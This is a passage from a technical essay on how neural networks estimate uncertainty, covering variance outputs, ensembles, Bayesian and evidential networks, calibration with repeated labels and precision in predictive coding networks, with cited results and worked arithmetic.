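Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call a network faithful if adding a variance output doesn't make its mean less accurate. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input.) During training, they multiply the gradient for the mean by the variance, which cancels the loss's division by the variance, and they stop the variance output from influencing any layers it shares with the mean. The mean then gets the same updates as it would in a network with no variance output, so it is just as accurate.

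The comparison used 11 standard datasets, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The faithful network had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on all 11, while the ordinary method did so on only one. On a dataset about naval vessels, the root-mean-square error was 0.533 with the ordinary method, 0.159 with β-NLL at 0.5, and 0.0247 with the faithful method. Among the methods that preserved the accuracy of the mean, the faithful one had the best calibration, or tied for it, on 8 of the 11 datasets.

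This protection can make the variance estimate worse. Jordahn and colleagues give an example where one input determines the mean and another determines the noise. If the network's shared layers are trained only to predict the mean, they may discard the second input, and the variance output then has no information about the noise. On a benchmark of molecular properties, the faithful method gave a worse likelihood than the ordinary loss for most properties.

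Their own method leaves a trained network unchanged and uses held-out data to fit simple linear variance estimates to its intermediate layers. The middle layers generally worked better than the last one. In two large chemistry models, discarding the predictions with the highest estimated variance reduced the average error almost as quickly as discarding those with the largest actual errors. A network trained only to predict can therefore contain a good deal of information about where its predictions will be wrong, although here the researchers had to extract it.

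Stirn and colleagues also tried to separate the two parts of the variance. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on clean images of handwritten digits. They argue that its variance output reflects only what the compression loses, since these images have no added noise. The variance was highest along the edges of the digits. They then added random noise in a rectangular patch whose angle depended on the digit, and trained a second network on the noisy images. Subtracting the first network's variances from the second's recovered the patch. The method requires clean and noisy versions of the same data, and each network was trained on only one of them.

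Yi and Bessa's cooperative method trains separate networks in turn. The first learns the mean by minimizing squared error. The second learns the variance from the squared errors around that fixed mean, using a loss based on the Gamma distribution, which squared Gaussian errors follow. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, then updates the mean and estimates model uncertainty while the variance stays fixed. The last two steps can be repeated.

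Yi and Bessa interpret the variance as data noise by assuming that the error in the mean, and with it the term (f − m)², shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. They tested the method on simulations of materials under deformation, where they knew the true noise. When they increased the training set from 50 sequences to 1,000, the error in the mean fell from 15.05 to 4.82 and the distance between the estimated and true noise distributions fell from 0.0210 to 0.0067, both to about a third of their initial values. This is consistent with errors in the mean distorting the noise estimate, although the extra data would also have helped the variance network directly.

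At every size of training set, the Gamma loss gave better noise estimates than β-NLL in the same role. The results were weaker on photographs of faces with several labels each. The method still estimated the noise better than its competitors, but its intervals had only 55 per cent coverage, against a target of 95. On image datasets where the test images differed systematically from the training images, the estimates of data noise and model ignorance both rose, although only the estimate of model ignorance should have.

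### Whether the variance is about the network

Defenders of the world-directed view can argue that with ideal training, the variance would contain only data noise. Seitzer and colleagues note that squared error, the ordinary likelihood and β-NLL all have the true mean as their optimum, and when the network outputs that mean, (f − m)² is zero. On this view, the extra 4 in the second town's variance is a mistake that better training would remove, along with the two-degree mistake in the mean.

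At the optimum, the noise variance equals the network's expected squared error, so the output's value there can't be used to tell which of the two it represents. They differ only while the predicted mean is wrong, and then the loss is lowest when the output variance matches the network's error. The variance is therefore about the network's own predictions if an output represents whatever training currently pushes it to match, but it could still be about noise in the world if an output represents what it would match at the end of ideal training.

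The variance output is at least a state of the running network, which computes it for every input. But it reflects how large past errors were on similar inputs, and doesn't monitor the current prediction. Suppose that, after training in the second town, someone changes a constant in the mean's output unit so that every prediction is two degrees too high. The expected squared error rises from 1 to 5, but the variance output stays at 1 because, in Nix and Weigend's design, it receives the input and the hidden units but not the mean. It would rise only with further training. Yi and Bessa's variance network learns from the mean network's errors without any access to that network's internal states.

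The variance affects the mean only during training, and its effect there would be wrong if the variance measured the network's own unreliability. The network should learn little from an error that is large because the outcome was noisy, but more from one that is large because the network has fitted the data badly. The ordinary loss reduces learning in both cases, as if all of the variance were noise, which is why Seitzer and colleagues' network got stuck. The faithful method removes the variance's effect on the mean.

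The variance is also a separate state from the prediction it accompanies. Jordahn and colleagues contrast it with the confidence of a two-class classifier. If the classifier's output changes smoothly across inputs, its confidence must pass through 50 per cent when the predicted class changes. A smooth mean puts no such limit on the variance, which can be high or low whatever the prediction is. This independence fits the higher-order view better than the reflexive one.

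## Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks

A variance output mixes a network's own error with the noise in the data. Other methods try to isolate the network's error by measuring disagreement. If several networks fit the training data about equally well but give different answers for a new input, the training data didn't determine the answer, and more data might. If they all put the chance at 50 per cent, the uncertainty more likely comes from the input.

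### Many predictions for one input

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. An engineer first chooses a *prior*, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights before training. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The result is the *posterior*, a distribution favouring weights that fit both the data and the prior. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, because that requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. A common approximation gives each weight its own bell curve, then adjusts the means and standard deviations until the combined distribution is as close to the posterior as possible.

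A Bayesian neural network draws a new value for every weight each time it makes a prediction, so its predictions for the same input vary. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to estimate the strength of a bright spot in a noisy image. They ran each image through the network 100 times and used the standard deviation of the predictions as a measure of model ignorance. The network also output a variance, which they used as a measure of data noise. When the spot was faint or absent, the noise estimate was high, because a faint spot is hard to distinguish from the background. But the 100 predictions for these images tended to be close together, because the images look alike and half of the training set had no spot.

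Dropout is a way to get many predictions with less computation. Engineers often switch off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one unit. They normally stop after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they continue, so each run uses a different part of the network and gives a slightly different answer. Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that some methods of this kind can be interpreted as approximations to a posterior.

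A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks with the same architecture and training data. They differ only in the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks might also have differed with a different sample of training data, but an ordinary ensemble doesn't measure this variation. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two sources of variation. They made many versions of a training set by giving each example a random weight, and trained an ensemble on each version. The random choices in training accounted for most of the disagreement among the networks, which helps explain why ordinary ensembles work as well as they do.

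### Splitting the total

Researchers usually measure the disagreement with entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Its highest value is 1, when p is 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction then splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The average entropy is the estimate of data noise. The disagreement is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much someone would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which weights are right.

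| Two members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.021 |

If one ensemble member gives a blurred digit a 0.9 probability of being a "3" and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as if both had output 0.5. The disagreement is 0.53 bits in the first case and 0 in the second, so it distinguishes the two cases, which the average probability alone can't.

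The last two rows have equal gaps between the members, but the disagreement is three times as large when the average is 0.9. Jain and Bates explain this by showing that, with plenty of data, the disagreement in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits) is roughly the variance of the predictions divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If predictions vary even though the true outcome is nearly certain, there is a lot left to learn. They also show that the disagreement roughly halves when the amount of data doubles.

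This subtraction works for anything that varies, so its result isn't necessarily about the network. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply it to a language model's answers under different clarifications of a user's request, where the disagreement measures how much of the uncertainty a clarification would remove. With an ensemble, the disagreement concerns the learned weights because only the weights differ.

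### Whether anything in the network represents the disagreement

When two ensemble members output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their disagreement is 0.53 bits, which is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Neither member contains that number or any trace of the other member, so a separate program has to run both and calculate it.

Even if we treat the whole ensemble as a single system, disagreement between its members isn't a representation of that disagreement. Averaging does let the disagreement affect the final answer. If one member outputs 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is less confident than either, but it is also the average when both members output 0.5.

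Bayesian networks come a little closer, because the approximate posterior stores a standard deviation for each weight. These numbers could represent how precisely the data determine the weights. But a single run uses one draw of each weight, and nothing in that run computes how much the answer would change with another draw. Dropout usually lacks even these learned numbers, since engineers choose how many units to switch off. With all three methods, an analyst therefore computes the disagreement about an answer from many runs, and no single prediction contains or depends on it.

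Ensemble disagreement also captures only part of a network's error. Suppose five networks learn to predict the noon temperature in a town where it averages 20 degrees, and all five predict 22. Their disagreement is zero, although each is two degrees off. A variance output would include the squared error of 4, but an ensemble's disagreement leaves out any error that its members share. As Hoarau explains, Jiménez and colleagues split a network's avoidable error into a bias, which remains after averaging over retrained networks, and a variance, which comes from the differences between those networks. They call current methods incomplete because the bias is intractable in practice. Jain and Bates's mathematical case for ensembles assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true process exactly, so it doesn't cover networks that are too simple for their task.

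Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, measured how far an ensemble can underestimate its own error. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes. More than 50 people labelled each photograph, so the share who chose each label approximates its true probability. The spread among eight networks implied an average squared error of 0.014, summed over the classes, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the actual error rose to 0.148, while the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014.

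### Networks that output a distribution over distributions

Evidential deep learning is meant to estimate model ignorance from a single run of one network. For a yes-or-no question, an evidential network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, instead of a probability. These define a Beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the network's answer, and its width is meant to show model ignorance. If α and β are both 1, the curve is flat and every probability is equally likely. If both are 100, the curve has a narrow peak at 0.5. A network could in principle output the flat curve for an unfamiliar image and the narrow one for an ambiguous image.

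Training is difficult because the data contain labels but no correct curves. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed the two main ways of training without correct curves.

One way to compute the loss is to compare the mean of the curve with the label. The flat curve and the narrow curve both have a mean of 0.5, so they have the same loss whatever the label is. Training therefore doesn't push the network toward either curve, and the width depends on accidents such as the starting weights.

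The other way is to calculate the loss for every probability on the curve and then average the losses. This penalizes width. If half the images in a group are 3s and half are 8s, a distribution concentrated at 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit for each image. A distribution divided equally between 0.9 and 0.1 has losses of 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. For the usual losses, a sufficiently flexible network can always reach the lowest possible loss with zero width, even when trained on very little data.

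Engineers counter this by adding a penalty for narrow curves. Jürgens and colleagues show that a popular family of penalties amounts to an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. The budget's size depends on the penalty strength an engineer chooses, not on how much the network has learned. They prove only that some strengths give the wrong width for some inputs, so a well-chosen strength might still work in practice.

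They examined this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true probability followed a known curve between 0.5 and 0.9. As a reference, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 samples and measured how much its predictions varied. They then compared the widths from evidential networks of the same design with this spread.

Without a penalty, the loss that averages over the curve produced almost no width. A penalty widened the curves, but they still differed substantially from the standard, especially where there were no training data. Penalties of very different strengths didn't noticeably help. With the loss that uses only the mean, repeated runs on identical data could give very different widths.

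Jürgens and colleagues say that this standard isn't necessarily the true measure of ignorance, since it depends on the architecture and the training method. It also measures only how much retrained networks differ, so an evidential network that matched it perfectly would, like an ensemble, fail to reveal mistakes that all the ensemble's members share. Evidential networks are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues say this is because flagging requires only a ranking of the inputs, so the widths can be useful for it without being correct. But when Johnson and colleagues tested the size of the estimates on photographs, an evidential network's estimate was 0.053 and its actual squared error was 0.430.

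In an evidential network, the width of the curve is a state of the running network and part of the same output as the answer, since α and β determine both. The two can still vary separately, because doubling α and β narrows the curve without moving its mean. This is roughly the arrangement that self-representational theories describe, in which a single state has two contents. However, the width lacks a dependable connection to the network's error, and the network makes no use of the width, since α and β are its final outputs.

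### Why one label is not enough

Better training methods can't fully solve this problem if each input has only one label. For example, a network might predict coin tosses without being able to tell the coins apart. In one collection, every coin is fair. In another, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. If someone tosses each coin once, both collections give heads half the time, and 0.5 is the best prediction for both. The records are identical, so they can't show whether the 0.5 reflects chance or the network's inability to distinguish the coins.

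A second toss of each coin settles the matter. Fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time, while the two-headed and two-tailed coins do so half the time and never give one of each. The useful quantity is how much more often two heads occur than they would if the tosses were unrelated:

p(two heads) − p(heads)²

This is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the fair coins and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the others. It is also the network's average squared error in predicting the probability of heads. That probability is 1 for a two-headed coin and 0 for a two-tailed coin, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 either way, and the squared error is 1/4.

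*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A network assigns many X-rays a 50 per cent chance that the bone needs a cast. If the scans are ambiguous, two doctors judging them independently will disagree on about half. If the scans are clear to doctors but the network can't tell which bones need a cast, the doctors will always agree.

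The doctors' judgements must be independent. If both had learned the same questionable rule for ambiguous scans, their agreement would make noise look like a gap in what the network has learned. Many outcomes also happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers or what the temperature is at noon on a given day. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this as a limit of the task itself, not just of their method.

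### Learning from repeated labels

Johnson and colleagues trained networks on pairs of labels for the same image. Such a network predicts one person's label, and then predicts a second person's label with the first one available. If the network already has the right probabilities, seeing the first label doesn't improve its second prediction. If it doesn't, the label helps. The researchers call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at someone else's answer. After training, they give the network one of its own answers as if it came from a person, and measure how much this raises the probability of the same answer:

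estimated squared error = p(answer) × [p(same answer again | answer) − p(answer)]

For the two-headed and two-tailed coins, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for the fair coins it is 0. They proved that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the estimate equals the average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the true ones. The proof assumes nothing about how the labels are produced, so it also covers mistakes that every member of an ensemble would share.

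On the photographs, the better of the two pair-trained networks had an estimated squared error of 0.054 and an actual one of 0.052. On the harder version of the task, the estimated error was 0.153 and the actual one 0.150. A network with the same basic architecture but a conventional uncertainty estimate had estimated errors of only 0.005 and 0.033, respectively, although its actual errors were about as large as the pair-trained network's. It learned from the same kind of labels but treated them as separate examples, so the improvement in the estimates came from keeping the pairs together.

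They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. The model may give a statement a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because many other statements about the digit are also true. To tell these cases apart, the researchers divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had already seen that statement. The ratio is 1 if seeing the statement doesn't change its probability, and one minus the ratio is an upper limit on the rate of false statements. The actual rate was usually slightly below this limit. But for a few malformed statements the ratio was 10,000 or more, which would be impossible if the model were calibrated.

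Ahdritz and colleagues instead considered a predictor that outputs a mixture of possible label distributions. The predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all the inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the proportions the mixture gives. The correct mixture is 0.5 every time for the fair coins, and half 0 and half 1 for the others. They proved that such a predictor's estimate of data noise equals the average true noise over the inputs that receive the same mixture.

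Two labels per input are enough for this if the noise is measured as 4p(1 − p), because two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Measuring it as entropy takes more labels. In their experiment, they divided photographs into 100 groups by the most probable label and the confidence that a network trained on single labels gave them. They then used the many human labels in CIFAR-10H to estimate the mixture for each group. The noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two clearly helped.

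When photographs were sorted by the kind of uncertainty, those with mostly model ignorance tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, which people recognised easily. Those with mostly data noise were generally poor or ambiguous pictures that people labelled differently. But the mix of the two kinds of uncertainty in a group isn't enough to tell which of its photographs the network misclassified.

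Both methods estimate something about the particular network. The coins or photographs in a group may be clear, and are grouped only because the network treats them alike. A network that could distinguish them would have a smaller error on the same data. In the method from Ahdritz and colleagues, however, researchers compile the estimate as a table after training, and the network never uses it.

The image classifiers from Johnson and colleagues compute more of the estimate internally. They output a table with a probability for every pair of labels, which contains both the answer and information about its reliability. As with evidential networks, the two can vary separately. The tables for the two collections of coins differ, but both give heads a probability of 0.5. Unlike the width of an evidential network's curve, the reliability information has been shown to be connected to the network's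 error. But someone still has to do the subtraction, and the network doesn't act on the result.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake and always avoid an unsafe patch. The network could see the patch only half the time. Here too, the network proposed paths and a rule written by the researchers chose among them. When the patch was hidden, the rule used the cheating ratio to reject paths that might cross it and choose safe ones.

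### Testing the estimates

Hoarau proposes a test that needs only one label per input. It groups inputs for which an ensemble's members make similar predictions and measures how often the outcome occurs in that group. The variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from that frequency. Dropout methods did well on photographs. Bayesian logistic regression, a simple model that can separate classes only with a straight boundary, was almost perfect on artificial data that suited it but poor on photographs. This suggests that the reliability of a posterior can depend on whether its assumptions hold.

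The test can't show whether a spread is the right size, though. Two members that output 0.9 and 0.1 for fair coins have a variance of 0.16. Their average squared distance from the observed frequency of 0.5 is also 0.16, so they pass. Two members that both output 0.5 for the same coins have no spread and also pass. The test checks whether the average prediction is right for each pattern of individual predictions. Relatedly, Hoarau proves that in an ensemble that passes perfectly, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives.

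Most researchers test estimates of model ignorance indirectly, by checking whether they flag unfamiliar inputs or pick out useful examples to label next. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared these tests with a direct one on fourteen methods, including dropout, ensembles and evidential networks. The direct test used repeated human labels to measure each network's *regret*, which is how much worse its prediction is than the best possible one. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking by how well they identified regret was almost unrelated to their ranking by how well they flagged unfamiliar images, with a correlation of 0.18 when those images resembled the training photographs and 0.04 when they didn't. Repeating the regret test with different random choices in training gave a correlation of 0.93, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch.

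The tests give different results because they measure different things. The ideal way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to compare how common an input is outside the training distribution with how common it is inside. This comparison doesn't measure whether the network's answer is wrong, since a network can do well on a rare input and badly on a common one. Choosing examples to label is a third task, in which a label is valuable if it improves predictions for many other inputs. Even selecting by the true regret generally gave worse examples than selecting by the ordinary entropy of the network's output.

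Their results also suggest another explanation for the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between estimates of noise and estimates of ignorance. On CIFAR-10H the true noise and the true regret have a correlation of 0.87, perhaps because networks make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pictures. Accurate estimates would therefore be correlated too, so such data can't show whether a method separates noise from ignorance. This makes the high correlations weaker evidence that current methods fail to do so.

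On two other datasets, the network's total error and its regret clearly differed, so separate estimates could have helped. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues found the best weighted combination of its noise and ignorance estimates and compared it with the better of the two alone. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random, the combination typically lowered the score by only 4 per cent on one dataset and 9 per cent on the other, to 0.40 and 0.28.

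## Precision in predictive coding networks

In most of the networks described so far, the uncertainty estimate doesn't affect how the trained network processes its current input. In a predictive coding network, precision can, because it is one of the terms in the equations that produce the network's internal states. These networks come from neuroscience, where Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of this kind in 1999 to explain responses in the visual cortex. Friston later recast it as approximate Bayesian inference. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022) point out in *Predictive Coding* that the original model had no precision and that Friston's version introduced it.

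### How the network settles

A predictive coding network is a stack of layers. The bottom layer holds the data, such as the pixels of an image. Each higher layer uses its own activities and weights to predict the activities of the layer below. The prediction error at a layer is the difference between its activities and the prediction from the layer above.

The network processes each input in two stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed while each activity moves in small steps towards the prediction from the layer above and towards values that would better predict the layer below. Precision sets the strength of both pulls, and the activities settle when the pulls balance. In the second stage, each weight changes in proportion to the precision-weighted error at one end of its connection times the activity at the other. This update needs only information from the two layers the weight connects.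 An ordinary network computes its output in a single pass and is then trained by backpropagation, which sends the output error back through all the layers.

*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) illustrates the first stage with an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. In the tutorial, the light depends on the square of the size, but this example treats the two as equal to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose the animal expects a size of 3 and its light receptor reads 2. If both have a precision of 1, the estimate settles halfway between them, at 2.5. If the receptor is noisier, with a precision of 0.25, the estimate settles at (1 × 3 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 2.8.

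### The value that precision settles at

Both stages reduce the same quantity, the *free energy*, which is low when the activities fit the data and one another. If ε is the error at a layer and π is its precision, then:

free energy = ½ × sum over layers of (π × ε² − ln π) + constant

For a single layer, this is the loss used to train a variance output, with 1/π in place of the variance. Here the logarithm stops the network from setting every precision to zero.

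The result for a variance output therefore applies here too. If A is the average of ε² at one layer over many inputs, the slope of the average free energy with respect to π is ½ × (A − 1/π). The slope is zero when π = 1/A, so a learned precision settles at the inverse of the average squared error at its layer. Bogacz derives the equivalent result for the variance.

At the bottom layer, the error is the difference between the data and a prediction. Its average square is the data noise plus the square of the network's own error, as with a variance output. Millidge and his co-authors relate this average to the intrinsic variance of the data, while Bogacz calls it the amount of error the animal makes in observing the light.

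At a hidden layer, the error is the difference between two of the network's own states, the layer's activity and the prediction from the layer above. In the food example, the hidden activity is the estimated size, and its precision describes how closely the estimates cluster around the expected size. Someone who holds the world-directed view can reply that the estimates are about food, so their variance represents how much pieces of food vary in size.

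A calculation with Bogacz's rules shows that these two variances can differ. Suppose the true sizes average 3 with a variance of 4, and the receptor adds noise with a variance of 1. The network already has the correct average size and receptor variance, and has to learn only the variance of the sizes. If the learned variance starts at the correct 4, each estimate lies four-fifths of the way from 3 to the reading. The readings have a variance of 5, so the estimates have a variance of 3.2. The learned variance therefore falls, which pulls the estimates closer to 3 and reduces their variance again. The learned variance settles at about 2.6.

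If the true sizes have a variance of 1, the same process keeps shrinking the learned variance towards zero. The network then has almost unlimited precision at its hidden layer and estimates a size of 3 for every piece of food. This happens because the network keeps only a single best estimate of each size. A fuller Bayesian calculation would include the uncertainty around each estimate, which is 0.8 in the first case, the difference between 3.2 and 4.

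Where the network's estimates differ from the actual food, the learned variance therefore tracks the estimates. It measures agreement between two internal states rather than accuracy. The network that always estimates 3 has perfect agreement at its hidden layer but is wrong about nearly every piece of food.

### An experiment with two sources of noise

*Predictive Coding, Precision and Natural Gradients* (Ofner, Ratul and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a learned precision would combine noise in the data with noise in the prediction. The network had one layer and one input unit, and the input had a mean of 5 and a variance of 2. The network predicted the input by multiplying a target value, which averaged 2.5, by a weight, so the correct weight was 2. It had to learn the weight and the precision at the same time.

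In one condition, the target had no noise, and the learned variance was about 2, the variance of the input. In the other, the target also had a variance of 2, and the researchers expected a total of 4. The network that weighted its errors by precision inferred this total. A version that learned without this weighting did not, and its estimates of both the weight and the precision fluctuated much more.

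The expected total of 4 is the sum of the two variances, which is correct only if the second noise is added to the prediction after the multiplication. If that noise passed through a weight of 2, its variance would be multiplied by 4, so it would contribute 8 and the total would be 10.

The experiment illustrates that one precision covers mismatches from both directions and does not separate their contributions. Ofner and colleagues note that the prediction's share comes from changes in the activity above and changes in the weights. But the experimenters added the noise in the prediction, and training would not have removed it. The noise made the prediction unreliable without corresponding to anything the network had failed to learn.

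In another test, the data had a variance of 10, and the researchers added noise to the prediction by randomly switching off 30 per cent of it. The learned variance still matched the data noise alone. This may be because the data averaged zero, so a good prediction would also be close to zero and switching off parts of it would change little.

### Networks without a learned precision

Most working predictive coding networks don't learn precision. They fix it at one for every unit, which reduces the free energy to a sum of ordinary squared errors. Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, say this is true of the large majority of those built for machine learning. Ofner and Stober (2023), in *PredProp*, also call it common practice and follow it themselves.

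Recent work continues the practice. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) explicitly fixes the variances at one and cites several earlier papers that did the same. *Error Highways* (2026), which trains very deep networks, and *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) both minimize unweighted squared errors. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) describes Friston's proposal that higher layers predict precision, but its own model fixes every layer's precision at one.

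Artificial predictive coding networks therefore usually lack an estimate of precision, the quantity that connects predictive coding to some theories of consciousness. A precision fixed at one can't represent reliability, because it stays the same whatever the errors are.

### Precision and the size of learning steps

Restoring precision might make learning more efficient. Ordinary gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. Natural gradient descent also divides by the *Fisher information*, which measures how much information the data carry about the parameter. This division makes the steps smaller where the loss curves sharply and larger where it is nearly flat.

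In their review, Millidge and colleagues show that if the prediction from above is held fixed, the Fisher information for a layer's activity equals the precision of its error. For a weight in a linear network, the Fisher information equals the precision multiplied by the variance of the activity the weight carries. They conclude that a network that weights its errors by precision in effect performs natural gradient descent.

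The connection is looser than this suggests. The ordinary gradient of the free energy already multiplies each error by its precision. A natural gradient would cancel that factor by dividing by the Fisher information. With an error of 0.5, a precision of 4 and a typical activity of 1, the ordinary step is proportional to 2 and the natural step to 0.5. Ofner and Stober add that the result assumes a linear network and leaves out the errors that reach a layer from below, which also change its activity. Their method estimates the variation in the gradients directly and divides by that.

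The Fisher information for a weight is partly about the network itself. If a connection is rarely active, or if the errors at its far end are very noisy, the data provide little information about what its weight should be. This is a form of model ignorance, which depends on both the noise and how much the network has learned.

*Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents uncertainty about its own parameters, with one probability distribution over each layer's weights and another over the layer's precision. The activities settle as before, but using errors averaged over these distributions. The network then updates the distributions with an exact formula that sums products of the activities at the two ends of each connection. The distribution over the weights narrows as the patterns of activity that use them recur.

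They tested the method on two artificial problems: a wave whose noise grew from left to right, and a cubic curve with training points only between −5 and −3 and between 3 and 5, which left a gap in the middle. As evidence that the network captured both the noise and the uncertainty due to missing data, they plotted its predictions for each problem but gave no numerical score.

The researchers compared their method with Bayes by Backprop, an established way of training Bayesian neural networks, on six standard regression datasets. Their method had lower prediction error on five and assigned the test data a higher probability on four. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 units, and the researchers say that larger ones would need an approximation that takes less computation.

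Uncertainty about the weights affects the activities in this network as they settle. Averaging the squared error over possible weights adds a penalty for activity that passes through uncertain weights, which pushes the network away from unfamiliar patterns. This effect can disappear when the network makes predictions. Tschantz and colleagues describe three ways to make them. The simplest uses the average weights and ignores the uncertainty. Another draws many sets of weights and averages the outputs, as with other Bayesian networks. The third calculates how the uncertainty carries through the layers in a single pass.

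### A network built from hierarchical Gaussian filters

Baskakovs and colleagues argue that predictive coding networks are slow and become less accurate as they get deeper because their precision is fixed at one. Their alternative is based on the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a model that psychologists use to study how people learn in changing environments. Every unit in their network has a mean and a precision, and both change with each example.

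The network first passes predictions down from layer to layer. (In this design the image is at the top and the label at the bottom, so each layer predicts the next one on the way to the label.) A unit's predicted mean is a weighted combination of the activities above it. Its predicted precision depends on the precision π it had after the previous example:

predicted precision = 1 / (1/π + exp(ω))

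The constant ω sets how much the unit's variance grows between examples. The network then compares the predictions with the actual values and updates each unit once. Suppose unit b predicts unit a through a weight w, and the activation function has slope g at that point. Then:

new precision of b = predicted precision of b + w² × g² × predicted precision of a

new mean of b = predicted mean of b + (w × g × predicted precision of a / new precision of b) × error at a

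If w and g are both 1, and the predicted precisions of b and a are 1 and 3, the new precision of b is 4 and its mean moves by three-quarters of the error. This calculation takes one step, whereas standard predictive coding networks typically need between 32 and 128 small steps to settle. The network then changes its weights, multiplying each error by a precision.

The connections in this example use *value coupling*, in which a higher unit predicts the mean of a lower one. The error at a doesn't appear in the formula for the new precision of b. That precision is 4 whether the error was 0.1 or 10. (For smooth activation functions the formula has an extra term that contains the error, but Baskakovs and colleagues use a function made of straight lines, for which the term is zero.)

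Over many examples, precision rises until the variance added between one example and the next cancels the gain from each new example. If each example adds 1 and ω is −10, the value the researchers used, precision levels off at about 149, however good or bad the predictions are. Baskakovs and colleagues say that in a network with only value coupling, precision converges to a point that depends on the network's structure rather than its accuracy. Errors affect precision indirectly, because they change the weights that appear in the formula, but a larger error doesn't lower the precision.

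In *volatility coupling*, a higher unit predicts how variable the lower unit will be. The higher unit's value is added to ω, so increasing it lowers the precision of the lower unit. The lower unit's squared prediction errors in turn update the higher unit. When these errors are larger than expected, the estimated volatility rises and the precision falls.

The researchers compared three kinds of network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained the networks on 60,000 pictures and tested them on 10,000. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly, averaged over three runs at the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy.

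| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | Hierarchical Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.31 | 85.70 | 88.00 |
| 2 | 64 | 87.84 | 87.14 | 88.51 |
| 2 | 128 | 88.98 | 88.43 | 89.22 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.43 | 59.34 | 86.42 |
| 8 | 64 | 88.23 | 71.56 | 87.31 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.83 | 78.13 | 87.31 |

With two hidden layers, the new network did slightly better than both backpropagation and standard predictive coding. With eight, it was about one percentage point behind backpropagation but far ahead of standard predictive coding. It also learned faster when trained on one picture at a time and recovered faster when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels of five classes.

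But the main experiments on speed and performance ran without volatility coupling. The accuracies in the table therefore show that a different update rule, with precisions that depend mostly on structure, works better than standard predictive coding in deep networks, but not that a network benefits from estimating how reliable its signals are.

Baskakovs and colleagues did turn on volatility coupling in a smaller test, in which networks had to separate two classes of points arranged in a four-armed spiral. With 6 layers, networks solved the task within 20 rounds of training with or without the coupling. With 16 layers, both kinds still learned, but the network with fixed precision was more accurate. In the coupled network, precision rose by several orders of magnitude and came to differ greatly between layers. This made the weighted errors more stable, but not the changes in the weights.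 A learning rule meant to compensate for the differences between layers only partly worked. The researchers regard the role of learned precision as the most important open question in their work.

### Predicting the reliability of a prediction

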